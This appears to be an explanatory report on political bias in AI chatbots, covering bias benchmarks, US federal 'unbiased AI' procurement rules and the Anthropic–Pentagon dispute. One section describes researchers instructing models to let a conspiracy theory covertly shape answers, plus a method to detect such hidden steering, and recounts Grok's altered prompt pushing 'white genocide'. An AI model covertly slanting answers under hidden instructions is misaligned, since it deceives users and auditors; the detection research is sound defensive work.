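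A month earlier, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) presented a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from an angry liberal one to an angry conservative one. On immigration, the wording ranges from a complaint about "racist border militarization" to a claim that the country "is being invaded". GPT-5 grades each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, offering political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The worst-case scores for two older models were 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reported an improvement of about 30% in its GPT-5 models.

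In OpenAI's evaluation, angry liberal questions produced more biased answers than angry conservative ones did. The models' common faults were stating personal opinions, covering only one side and amplifying the user's view. They rarely dismissed that view. They probably amplified angry liberal views more readily than angry conservative ones, though OpenAI did not publish separate figures that would confirm this.

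OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political slant. Most conversations are not about politics, so that figure is a weak measure of how the model handles the subject. OpenAI tested only its own models, and Fox News described the work as part of a broader push to reassure users.

*ConsistencyAI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models without the companies' involvement. Each model was asked for five facts on each of 15 topics, and every request was repeated 100 times with a different description of the user. Software then compared the meaning of the answers. Grok-4 was the most consistent, scoring 0.91 against an average of 0.86. The test can detect a model that gives a coal miner and a climate activist different facts, but a model that gave everyone the same one-sided facts would also score very well.

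### Detecting a hidden instruction

A developer can also slant a model through its system prompt, which users often cannot see. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) adapts a statistical method to detect such a change from the model's answers alone.

An auditor can test whether a model's answers have changed by asking it a few general questions about politics or religion, several times each, and repeating them later. Software converts every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages each batch, and calculates how similar the two averages are. Some difference is normal, because a model rarely gives the same answer twice. So the auditor mixes the old and new answers to each question, splits them at random into two new batches, and compares those, repeating the split and comparison many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits differ as much as the real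 batches did, chance is an unlikely explanation, and somebody has probably changed something.

In one experiment, Kröger and Barkett instructed models to let belief in a particular conspiracy theory subtly guide their answers without mentioning it, then asked them only general political questions. For each of three models, their method correctly classified at least 98 of 100 cases, some of which had no hidden instruction. It also correctly classified all 50 cases using either Grok 4's real system prompt or a version they had altered to add a conservative Christian outlook, though they tried no other alterations.

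The method detects a change but not its political direction, and even typing errors in a system prompt can trigger it. It would also miss any slant that was present before the audit began. Kröger and Barkett did not test whether it detects steering by retraining, which leaves no instruction to find.

### Why the results conflict

In June 2026 the Washington Post put the Dartmouth and Stanford questions to six models and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter marked by hand whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones in 3%. The figures were 43% and zero for Claude Opus 4.8, and 40% and 33% for Grok 4.3 (Mediaite, *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal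 Bias*). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers. The Post has a content partnership with OpenAI, so it had no obvious commercial reason to make that company look worst.

OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that most people do not use Claude this way and that it usually has more room for context. The objection is reasonable, because a 30-word limit leaves only about 15 words for each of two opposing arguments. But Gemini fit both in almost every time, so the limit shows what a model leaves out when space is short without forcing it to take sides.

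Length and format probably also explain why the results for OpenAI's models differ so much between tests. In the Swedish study, these models gave neutral or hedged responses more often than the others. But when researchers demanded a single name in each of nearly 500 races before the November 2026 US midterms, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers, while Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92%. Convovo, a design studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, ran this experiment through the interface for software developers, as IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reported. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined to answer the same question.

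A Princeton team tested ChatGPT under more ordinary conditions, in the accounts of 167 people in five states with close Senate races. About a week after the election, these users asked whom they should have voted for based on one priority, such as the cost of childcare. According to Princeton CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026), ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers (5.5%), compared with 2 of 576 before the election. Most of those 34 answers favoured Democrats. The lean that Convovo found therefore also appears in normal use, but rarely as direct advice on how to vote.

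Grok's results show how much depends on the task:

| Test | Model | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison, 2025 | xAI's models | Answer 30 questions for users to rate | Second most left-leaning of eight companies |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Grok 4 | Argue both sides | 96% of pairs even-handed |
| Blaze Media, 2026 | Grok 4.3 | Agree or disagree with 62 propositions | Right of centre |
| Mediaite, 2026 | Grok 4.3 | Answer in 30 words | 40% left only, 33% right only, 27% both |
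| IBTimes UK, 2026 | Grok 4.7 | Name one candidate, with web search | 92% Republican |
| IBTimes UK, 2026 | Grok 4.7 | Name one candidate, without web search | 27 refusals and 3 Democrats in 30 races |

The last row also shows that how researchers count refusals affects the result. Counting them as neutral would make Grok neutral in 90% of those races, while excluding them would leave only races in which it picked a Democrat.

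Summarizing political lean as a single position between left and right can mislead. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared the biographies of 1,614 American politicians on Wikipedia and on Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI's model writes. For nine in ten Republicans, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it, but this was true of only about half the Democrats. The politicians' own ideology explained the difference. Grokipedia moved the most conservative politicians further right and the most liberal ones further left, so an average over all the biographies would hide much of the effect.

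Disputed facts cause problems for every method. Anthropic's grader scores responses on whether they give equally strong evidence for both sides, so a model may lose points for honestly reporting that one side's evidence is weaker. OpenAI does not count factual disagreement as dismissing the user. Its grader must therefore classify a model's rejection of the word "invaded" as either correcting a fact or dismissing an opinion, which is part of what the two parties disagree about.

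Graders may also have a slant. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. A grader with the same tendencies could report a left slant in balanced answers and miss a right slant in others. Using graders from two companies, as the Princeton team did, is sensible, but it does not help if both graders make the same mistake.

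### Can a model be neutral?

Schaul reports that many scholars believe political neutrality is impossible. Any answer includes some arguments and leaves out others, which requires a judgment about what deserves inclusion. The middle position is also political, and it tends to benefit whichever side is already stronger. Harrison likewise notes that a neutral stance may reinforce the status quo.

The Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Gemini gave arguments for and against, and no other model offered an argument for conquest. No answer satisfies both readers who think conquest is simply wrong and readers who think it is debatable. The first group will object that Gemini made conquest look respectable, and the second will object that the other models left out a side. Ceren Budak, a professor at the University of Michigan, told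 the Post that neutrality is only one of the values people care about, and that harm to vulnerable groups concerns her more.

People with opinions wrote the training text, so a model may never be free of those opinions. Banyas and colleagues accept that this may be true, but they argue that a model that gives everyone the same facts may still be less partial than one that does not.

The usual reply to the impossibility argument is that neutrality can be a matter of degree. People can see that Alibaba's model was more one-sided than Google's on the death penalty without having a perfectly neutral answer for comparison. Readers from both parties largely agreed about which way the models leaned, and a short instruction reduced the slant they perceived. OpenAI takes a similar view of its own test, in which even the reference answers its staff prepared as examples of objectivity did not get a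 perfect score of zero.

The reply is convincing for comparisons between answers to a question that plainly has two sides, but it leaves open which questions those are. Hall, who thinks models should be more neutral, calls neutrality "not a panacea" and advises companies to decide which values they will not compromise on. He thereby accepts part of the impossibility argument, since someone has to choose those values. He writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that, until better tools exist, technology executives are in effect choosing the models' ideological direction.

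Another solution, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman proposed in 2023, is to make the default model as neutral as possible and let users adjust it, because "neutral" means different things to different people. Hall sees the appeal, as no company would then dictate values to everyone, but he worries that people would hear only what they already believe. Models respond strongly to views that users state. Miyazaki and Hall gave five models imaginary Japanese voters and asked which party each voter should support. Changing a voter's policy views moved the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing demographic details such as gender or region moved them by at most 7. ChatGPT's memory has a much weaker effect. Princeton CITP found only a slight tilt towards the user's own party when memory was on, and the evidence was not conclusive.

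### Where the slant comes from

Slant can enter a model when a company chooses the training text, when the workers it hires score the model's answers, or when staff write the system prompt. The evidence that training text contributes is circumstantial but fairly strong. xAI promotes Grok as "anti-woke", and the social media company Gab says it built its model, Arya, on conservative principles. Yet in the Post's test, both models gave only left-leaning arguments more often than only right-leaning ones. Progressive safety staff are an unlikely cause at either company. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* suggests that Grok learned from the same data as its rivals, or from text that their models produced. If it learned from their models' text, the choices of the rivals' staff could have affected Grok too.

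To test whether later training causes the left lean, Rozado examined five base models in addition to the 24 chatbots. Base models have learned from raw text but have not been trained in conversation. They did not show the lean, which would suggest that later training causes it, but their answers were so incoherent that he considered the result inconclusive. Even a firmer result would not identify who was responsible, because during later training outside workers score answers, product staff choose a style, and safety staff add limits. Sakhawat and colleagues found that closed models were more culturally progressive than models anyone can download. Safety training might explain this, but so might differences in data or size.

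Some critics attribute the slant to employees' politics. Blaze Media describes most big AI companies as leftist organisations and cites donations to Democrats by Altman and by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Shared opinions could well influence which answers staff reward. But Blaze Media concedes in the same article that nobody may ever know whether the slant is intentional or a side effect of the source material.

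Web searches are another possible source of political lean. When Parikh turned off search for a sample of 30 races, ChatGPT still chose Democrats in 24, but Grok's preference for Republicans disappeared. He concluded that ChatGPT's choices were mostly settled before it searched, while Grok's depended on its search terms and sources, which often included conservative voter guides. He could not rule out a hidden instruction. Every request to Grok carried about 1,240 tokens (fragments of text) that the researchers could neither read nor remove, according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92%, GPT chose Democrats*.

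Deliberate steering has happened at least once. In May 2025 an employee's change led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Kröger and Barkett cite this as a known case of a clearly biased system prompt, though the altered text never became public. The Decoder suspects another intervention because Grok 4.3 took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights that matched Musk's. That is plausible, but the match is weak evidence of who was responsible for Grok's position.

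The traits that Anthropic rewards in training are meant to move Claude towards the political centre, but the company did not report how Claude scored before that training, so their actual effect is unknown. Developers could measure the effect of each training stage by giving the same political questions to saved copies of a model from before and after it. Outsiders cannot do this with a closed model because they only have access to the finished version.

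## What do the US rules on “unbiased AI” require of developers?

The US rules on "unbiased AI" bind only companies that sell language models to the federal government, and they mostly require those companies to hand over documents. President Trump set the policy on 23 July 2025 in Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). In December, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal purchasing, told agencies how to carry out the order in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025).

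Trump presented the order as a decision about purchasing. He wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market but had an obligation not to buy models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". This argument is strong because every customer chooses what to buy, and an agency that answered citizens' questions with a slanted chatbot would spread that slant in the government's name.

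The main objection is that a developer may train one underlying model for all its customers, so a condition in a federal contract can change the model its other customers get. In joint comments with other civil society organisations, the digital rights group EFF (2026) similarly accused the administration of trying to "weaponize the federal procurement process" to influence developers' decisions. The Constitution also limits the conditions a government can attach to a contract.

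### The two principles

Agencies may buy only models that developers have built in line with two Unbiased AI Principles. The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological neutrality principle requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must also not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs "unless those judgments are prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

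That exception makes the neutrality principle less strict than the order's title suggests. A user can still ask for a partisan speech. Trump also told OMB to let vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. On a literal reading, a developer that published the political judgments it built into its model would not break the rule against encoding them, whichever side they favoured, but the model would still have to answer neutrally. Publishing a constitution gives critics such as Rufo text to object to, but it could also count in the developer's favour under the order.

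The order's definition of DEI in AI has four parts: suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating which races or sexes appear in a model's outputs, incorporating certain concepts, and discriminating by race or sex. Few people would defend distorting facts or discriminating, and developers can check for discrimination with an ordinary group-bias test, such as the hiring experiment by Gao and colleagues. The concepts are more contentious. Trump listed critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism, which conservatives associate with the left, and no right-wing equivalent.

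The order also does not explain what it means to incorporate a concept. If a user asks why employers reject some applicants and a model mentions unconscious bias, officials might disagree about whether the answer is an ideological judgment or a summary of published research. Leaving the research out could breach the truth-seeking principle.

Trump gave three examples of bad behaviour by models he did not name. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers, in images. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people, and a third answered that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Two of these examples involve images, but the order's purchasing rule covers only large language models, which it defines by their ability to answer in natural language.

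Vought repeated both principles almost word for word but left out "such as DEI", and his memo names no other ideology. An official who read only the memo could reject a model for a conservative slant as easily as for a progressive one. But a budget director cannot amend a presidential order, so DEI remains the only authoritative example of a dogma.

### Scope and deadlines

The memo applies to every executive and military department, and to any language model an agency buys, however the agency plans to use it. It exempts national security systems, although Vought encouraged agencies to apply the principles there where practicable. An army office that buys a chatbot for routine paperwork must therefore follow the memo, while a unit that buys one for intelligence work need not. (The Pentagon's own contract terms are a separate matter.)

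Agencies do not have to apply the memo to models they obtain under a free open-source licence, but they should check those models against the principles before using them. They should apply the guidance to image and voice generators where practicable. The memo does not cover a contractor's incidental use of AI for its own administration, or the development of general testing standards, which is the kind of work NIST does. Vought therefore did not commission a common test of neutrality.

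Trump had given OMB 120 days to issue guidance, and Vought took about three weeks longer. From 11 December 2025, agencies had to include terms covering the principles in every new request for bids or order for a language model. They also had to add these terms to existing contracts where practicable, before using any option to extend them. By 11 March 2026, they had to update their purchasing policies.

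Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the memo expires after two years, on 11 December 2027, unless the budget director decides otherwise. The order has no end date, so agencies would still have to buy only compliant models after the memo expires, but they would have no instructions for identifying them.

### An example: buying a public chatbot

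Suppose a federal agency wants a chatbot to answer the public's questions about pensions. A software company, the vendor, offers one that runs on a model from a separate developer. The agency must request four things:

- The acceptable use policy, in which the developer distinguishes appropriate from inappropriate uses of the model.
- A model, system or data card that summarises the training, the known risks and the test scores.
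- Resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides.
- A way for users to send feedback about outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough.

Large developers already publish most of the minimum package. It does not have to include a test for political slant, though a system card may contain one.

Vought suggested that agencies might want more information about models that the public will use, and he gave them a longer list to choose from. This agency could ask for the system prompt, particularly any instructions for handling evidence that is incomplete or open to interpretation. It could ask which kinds of output the safety filters block and how testers have probed the model for bias. It could also ask for the methods and results of the vendor's bias evaluations, such as the memo's example of testing pairs of prompts on political topics. The software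 company would have to disclose any filters, instructions or further training it had added. Agencies should generally avoid demanding the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which a competitor could use to copy it.

The agency's own staff then judge whether the model complies. Vought set no pass mark and did not require an outside tester.

A few months later, a member of the public asks the chatbot why women receive smaller pensions than men on average. It answers that the cause is systemic sexism, and he complains that this is ideology. The memo requires agencies to give their own users a way to report violations, but it does not clearly extend this to the public, so he may have to send his complaint to the vendor's inbox.

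If the complaint reaches the agency, its staff must decide whether the answer was untruthful and whether the developer intended it. The answer probably fails the truth-seeking principle, because pensions depend on pay and years of work, and economists disagree about how much discrimination contributes to those differences. The rule covers judgments that developers "intentionally encode", and intent is much harder to establish because the model may have picked up the phrase from its training text.

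If the agency finds a violation, the vendor gets a reasonable period to correct it, perhaps by adding a line to the system prompt that asks for several explanations. If the vendor refuses, the agency can terminate the contract for default and charge the vendor the cost of removing the system. To support termination, agencies should specify in the contract which disclosures are "material to eligibility and payment".

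A vendor that tries to correct a fault but only partly succeeds is in a less certain position. The memo describes termination as a response to a refusal to take corrective action, while the order allows it for noncompliance that continues after the correction period, even if the vendor tried to comply. The software company might not be able to correct the fault, because only the developer can retrain the model, and Vought acknowledged that fixes may depend on the developer's willingness to help. The man who complained cannot sue under the order, because it creates no rights enforceable against the government.

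### What the documents cannot settle

Vendors conduct the bias evaluations on Vought's longer list themselves, so they can choose tests on which their models do well. xAI did well in Anthropic's test of even-handedness but poorly when American users rated its models' answers for slant, and nothing in the memo would stop the company from submitting only the first result. Without a pass mark, an agency also cannot tell whether a low score, such as Llama 4's in Anthropic's test, is a violation or just a weak performance.

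Neither Trump nor Vought provided a test for what is "ideological", so officials have to use their own judgment, and two agencies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A vendor that cannot predict how agencies will judge its model has a reason to avoid any answer, even an accurate one, that might annoy whoever is in office.

A system prompt is useful evidence of what a developer wanted, but it doesn't show how the model behaves. Training shapes most of a model's behavior before anyone writes a prompt, so a slanted model can have a neutral prompt, and a clumsy prompt can do little harm. To find out whether it has bought a slanted model, the agency would have to ask the model the same questions many times, and the memo does not require that.

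Trump told OMB to account for technical limitations, avoid being over-prescriptive and let vendors comply in different ways. This loose approach may be better than a stricter one, because a detailed government test of acceptable political answers would give officials far more power over what models tell people. Asking for documents also gives a buyer useful information about training, limits and known faults, most of which a careful customer would want anyway. But the looseness protects vendors only while officials use it sparingly, because a vague rule also lets an official find a violation in almost any model.

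The disclosure list also creates a need for work that other officials had attacked. Nine months after NIST dropped "AI fairness" from its research agreement and Jordan wrote to the AI companies, Vought invited agencies to ask vendors for bias evaluations and for red teaming against "incidents of bias in generated output". He did not say whether he meant group bias or political slant, although his example of paired prompts is about politics. A company that had closed its bias team to placate officials would have struggled to answer such requests. The acceptable use policy, the first item on the minimum list, is also part of the companies' safety work.

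### What agencies have done since March 2026

Some departments have turned the memo into their own rules. The Department of Energy (DOE) issued its letter to contracting staff on 8 May 2026, almost two months after the deadline. DOE's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) sets mandatory policy for the whole department, along with internal controls, documentation standards and contractual safeguards. The housing department, HUD, announced an instruction on buying AI that implements the order and the memo.

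Anthropic is the clearest case of a developer losing federal business in 2026. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, ended its OneGov agreement with the company, which had made Claude available across all three branches of government. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms* (2026) connects this to the dispute over limits on military use, not to the Unbiased AI Principles.

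It may be hard to detect when an agency rejects a vendor over the principles. Vought allowed agencies to use vendors' disclosures more broadly when comparing bids, if the agencies announce this in advance. An agency that dislikes a vendor's bias results could then give the bid a lower score and choose a competitor without formally finding a violation.

### The GSA contract clause

GSA has more influence than a single department because many agencies buy through it. By December 2025, 43 agencies had signed up for its cheap AI deals, some of which cost $1 or less for an agency-wide licence, according to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025). In March 2026, GSA proposed a standard clause for AI contracts, and it had rewritten it twice by the end of September.

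The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), went well beyond the memo. It would have required vendors to make "commercial efforts" to keep their systems free of "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". This restored the example that Vought had dropped. The government could also have tested a system at any time with its own benchmarks, with no duty to reveal them.

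The March draft also directly affected safety work. GSA wanted a licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose", and it wanted to bar the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". Under the draft, vendors did not have to retrain the model to comply. Refusals that came from training would therefore apparently have been allowed, but not those that came only from the vendor's usage policy.

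Industry objected, and in June GSA published a narrower version. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that GSA dropped the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion and the licence for any lawful purpose. A vendor would receive written notice of a violation, enough information to understand it, and a chance to correct it before termination. The June draft kept the neutrality duty and, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), expressly prohibited vendors from introducing partisan or ideological bias through training data, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), system prompts or other settings.

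More than 75 comments followed. According to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued that contractors who only operate someone else's model cannot guarantee its neutrality. Palantir, a data company that offers other developers' models on its platform, called it irrational to hold such a platform responsible for everything a third party's system does, and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. The software industry group BSA asked for widely available evaluation methods instead of "undisclosed, bespoke government standards".

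GSA issued the present clause on 28 September 2026. It took the form of a class deviation, a change to an agency's purchasing rules that can take effect before formal rulemaking. The three versions differ most in these respects:

| | March draft | June draft | September clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | AI systems of every kind | Language models that process government data | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
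| Duty on answers | "Commercial efforts" towards truthfulness and neutrality, with DEI as the named dogma | Truthfulness and neutrality, with no named dogma | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's share of removal costs | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

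Most of the neutrality language is therefore gone, including the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the changes and attributed them to "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually", according to FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. She also pointed out that GSA was limited in how much it could remove, because the executive order still requires agencies to buy models that follow the principles. An agency that orders through GSA may need to add its own terms to satisfy Vought's memo.

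Officials also keep some discretion over content. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the clause still entitles the government to documents on how a vendor tests for compliance with the principles, and to automated assessments of a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, supports testing for bias but said she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought that an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor", though with less opportunity than the earlier drafts gave. Their worry is reasonable, because the government can suspend a model at any time and so can act on a test result without first proving a breach.

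One of the more helpful provisions for safety teams has survived from the first draft. It requires a vendor to tell the government within seven days about a material change that significantly increases a model's bias, weakens its safety guardrails or makes its answers less truthful. Staff who oppose loosening a safeguard can therefore tell their managers that the company would have to report the change to a major customer. Managers could still go ahead, because the vendor only has to notify the government.

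The clause became mandatory for new GSA requests for bids on 19 October 2026, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. GSA planned to extend it to its largest family of contracts, the Multiple Award Schedule, on 6 November, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The wording may change again during formal rulemaking, which is still to come and will include another round of public comments.

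### The order on state laws

Vought's memo coincided with another executive order, in which Trump sought to limit states' power to regulate AI and establish a single national policy, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. The December 2025 order extended the argument about truthfulness from purchasing to anti-discrimination law. Trump contended that some state laws could force models to produce false results, citing a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which covers AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending.

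He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws, including any that require models to alter truthful outputs. He also wanted the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, to explain when such a law would conflict with the federal ban on deceptive business practices. These instructions to federal agencies place no duty on developers. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so developers must keep obeying it until Congress overrides it, a court blocks it or the state changes it.

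Trump's argument is plausible for some predictions. Suppose a lender's model correctly estimates that applicants with unstable incomes are more likely to miss payments, and one racial group has more such applicants. If a state penalised the lender for the resulting gap in approvals, the lender might adjust the estimates to close it, making them less accurate. In the study by Wang and colleagues, telling models to be unbiased made them worse at recognising real differences between groups, which also offers some support for his argument.

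The argument is much weaker where a model treats equally qualified people differently. A model that preferred one of Gao and colleagues' matched candidates because of a name was not responding to any difference in qualifications, so a law requiring equal treatment in that case does not make the model less truthful. An interview decision is also not a statement of fact, unlike a date or a default rate. Whether a state law distorts the truth therefore depends on what it requires in each kind of decision.

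States have continued to act on AI since the order. On 17 November 2026 New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the state's RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, as Crowell & Moring noted.

Vought's longer list lets federal agencies ask about changes a vendor made to comply with a regulation from any government "other than the U.S. Federal Government". Read literally, this wording covers Colorado as well as the European Union. A vendor that adjusted its hiring model to obey a state law might have to report the change to a federal buyer, who could regard it as ideological. GSA's clause is narrower and covers only changes made for foreign governments.

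## What happened between Anthropic and the Pentagon?

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every contractual limit on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Trump administration blacklisted the company in February and March 2026, and by early October the Pentagon had announced that it no longer used Anthropic's products. Much of the evidence comes from emails, memoranda and sworn statements that the parties filed in two lawsuits.

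### A supplier with Top Secret clearance

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months, then granted it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allowed the company to support classified projects. In June 2025 officials approved Claude at the highest level of cloud security for unclassified data, and in July the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

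Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon contained both limits throughout this period. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon did not regard the limits as a security risk at the time. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), its main filing in the second lawsuit, quotes Pentagon officials who called Claude "far and away the best" model.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

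The dispute began when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's new platform for AI tools. The Pentagon said that Anthropic must first remove all its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". From 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated by email and exchanged draft contract language.

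Amodei's case against autonomous warfare was mostly technical. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), its September ruling on the dispute, the D.C. Circuit said such a use could involve Claude identifying a military target, determining that the conditions for an attack are met, and launching a weapon. Anthropic had concluded from its training and testing that Claude could not yet do this reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. The company's limit did not cover every lethal use. Amodei said in June 2026 that he did not know whether the US military had used Claude in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but that such a use would not have crossed the company's lines.

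His first reason on surveillance was technical, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. His second was that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible "that existing law was not written to address". The second reason is a judgment about law and privacy, and a more reliable model would make that problem worse. An official could fairly reply that Congress should decide whether the law is out of date. Michael held that Anthropic should trust the Pentagon and its principle of lawful use.

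On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a policy for all vendors. In the "responsible AI" subsection of his AI strategy memorandum, headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. Michael would therefore have needed an exception to that policy to give Anthropic what it wanted.

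Six days later Amodei wrote to Michael that his proposals were based on knowledge of how the models behave and where they fail, and that he was not second-guessing the department's operations. By then the argument was also becoming public. Amodei published a long essay that month calling for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies", and discussed the subject with the New York Times in February. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

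### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic representatives on 24 February. Sarah Heck, the company's head of policy, later described the meeting in a statement that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he said other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He did not say Claude was unsafe or insecure.

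He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president power over private industry for national defence. He warned that the department could use the law to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

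Rita Lin, the district judge in California, later cited this second threat as evidence that Hegseth did not really see Anthropic as a danger. The two threats do not completely contradict each other, because a department that depends on a supplier has more reason to worry if it distrusts that supplier. But using the Act would have left the military relying on models from a company it soon accused of being capable of sabotage.

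Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation. But he said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access Hegseth wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

### The blacklisting and the removal of Claude

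At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. He warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during that time.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that the company wanted to "seize veto power" over military operations, "cloaked in the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". He directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred any company that did business with the military from doing business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this last order.

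Other agencies acted quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, and State Department officials passed on instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic, "per POTUS". The agency that looks after nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, many afraid of what the orders might mean for companies associated with it.

The Pentagon wrote down its reasons only after the announcement. Michael's four-page memorandum is dated Monday 2 March, one business day after the posts, and the court found no other analysis behind the designation it reviewed. Michael argued that the risk had grown in stages as Anthropic first insisted on terms stricter than the law, then asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain", then became "increasingly hostile" through the press, and finally as its leaders questioned how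 the military was using Claude during active operations.

On 3 March Hegseth signed two designations under separate laws. One law concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a national security system, and the other covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notices, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." He wrote this two days after calling the company "a hostile party", which suggests that he saw the designation partly as a way to get better terms.

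Anthropic and the Pentagon did not reach a deal. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told them to extend the ban to contractors' defence work. According to Anthropic, Hegseth also cancelled the $200 million agreement. The company filed both lawsuits on 9 March.

Lin suspended the two social media orders and one designation on 26 March, and AP (2026) reported that the government then let federal employees and contractors keep using Claude. But on 8 April the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation, which left the Pentagon's own ban in place. Even so, White House staff discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model that month, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun to use it.

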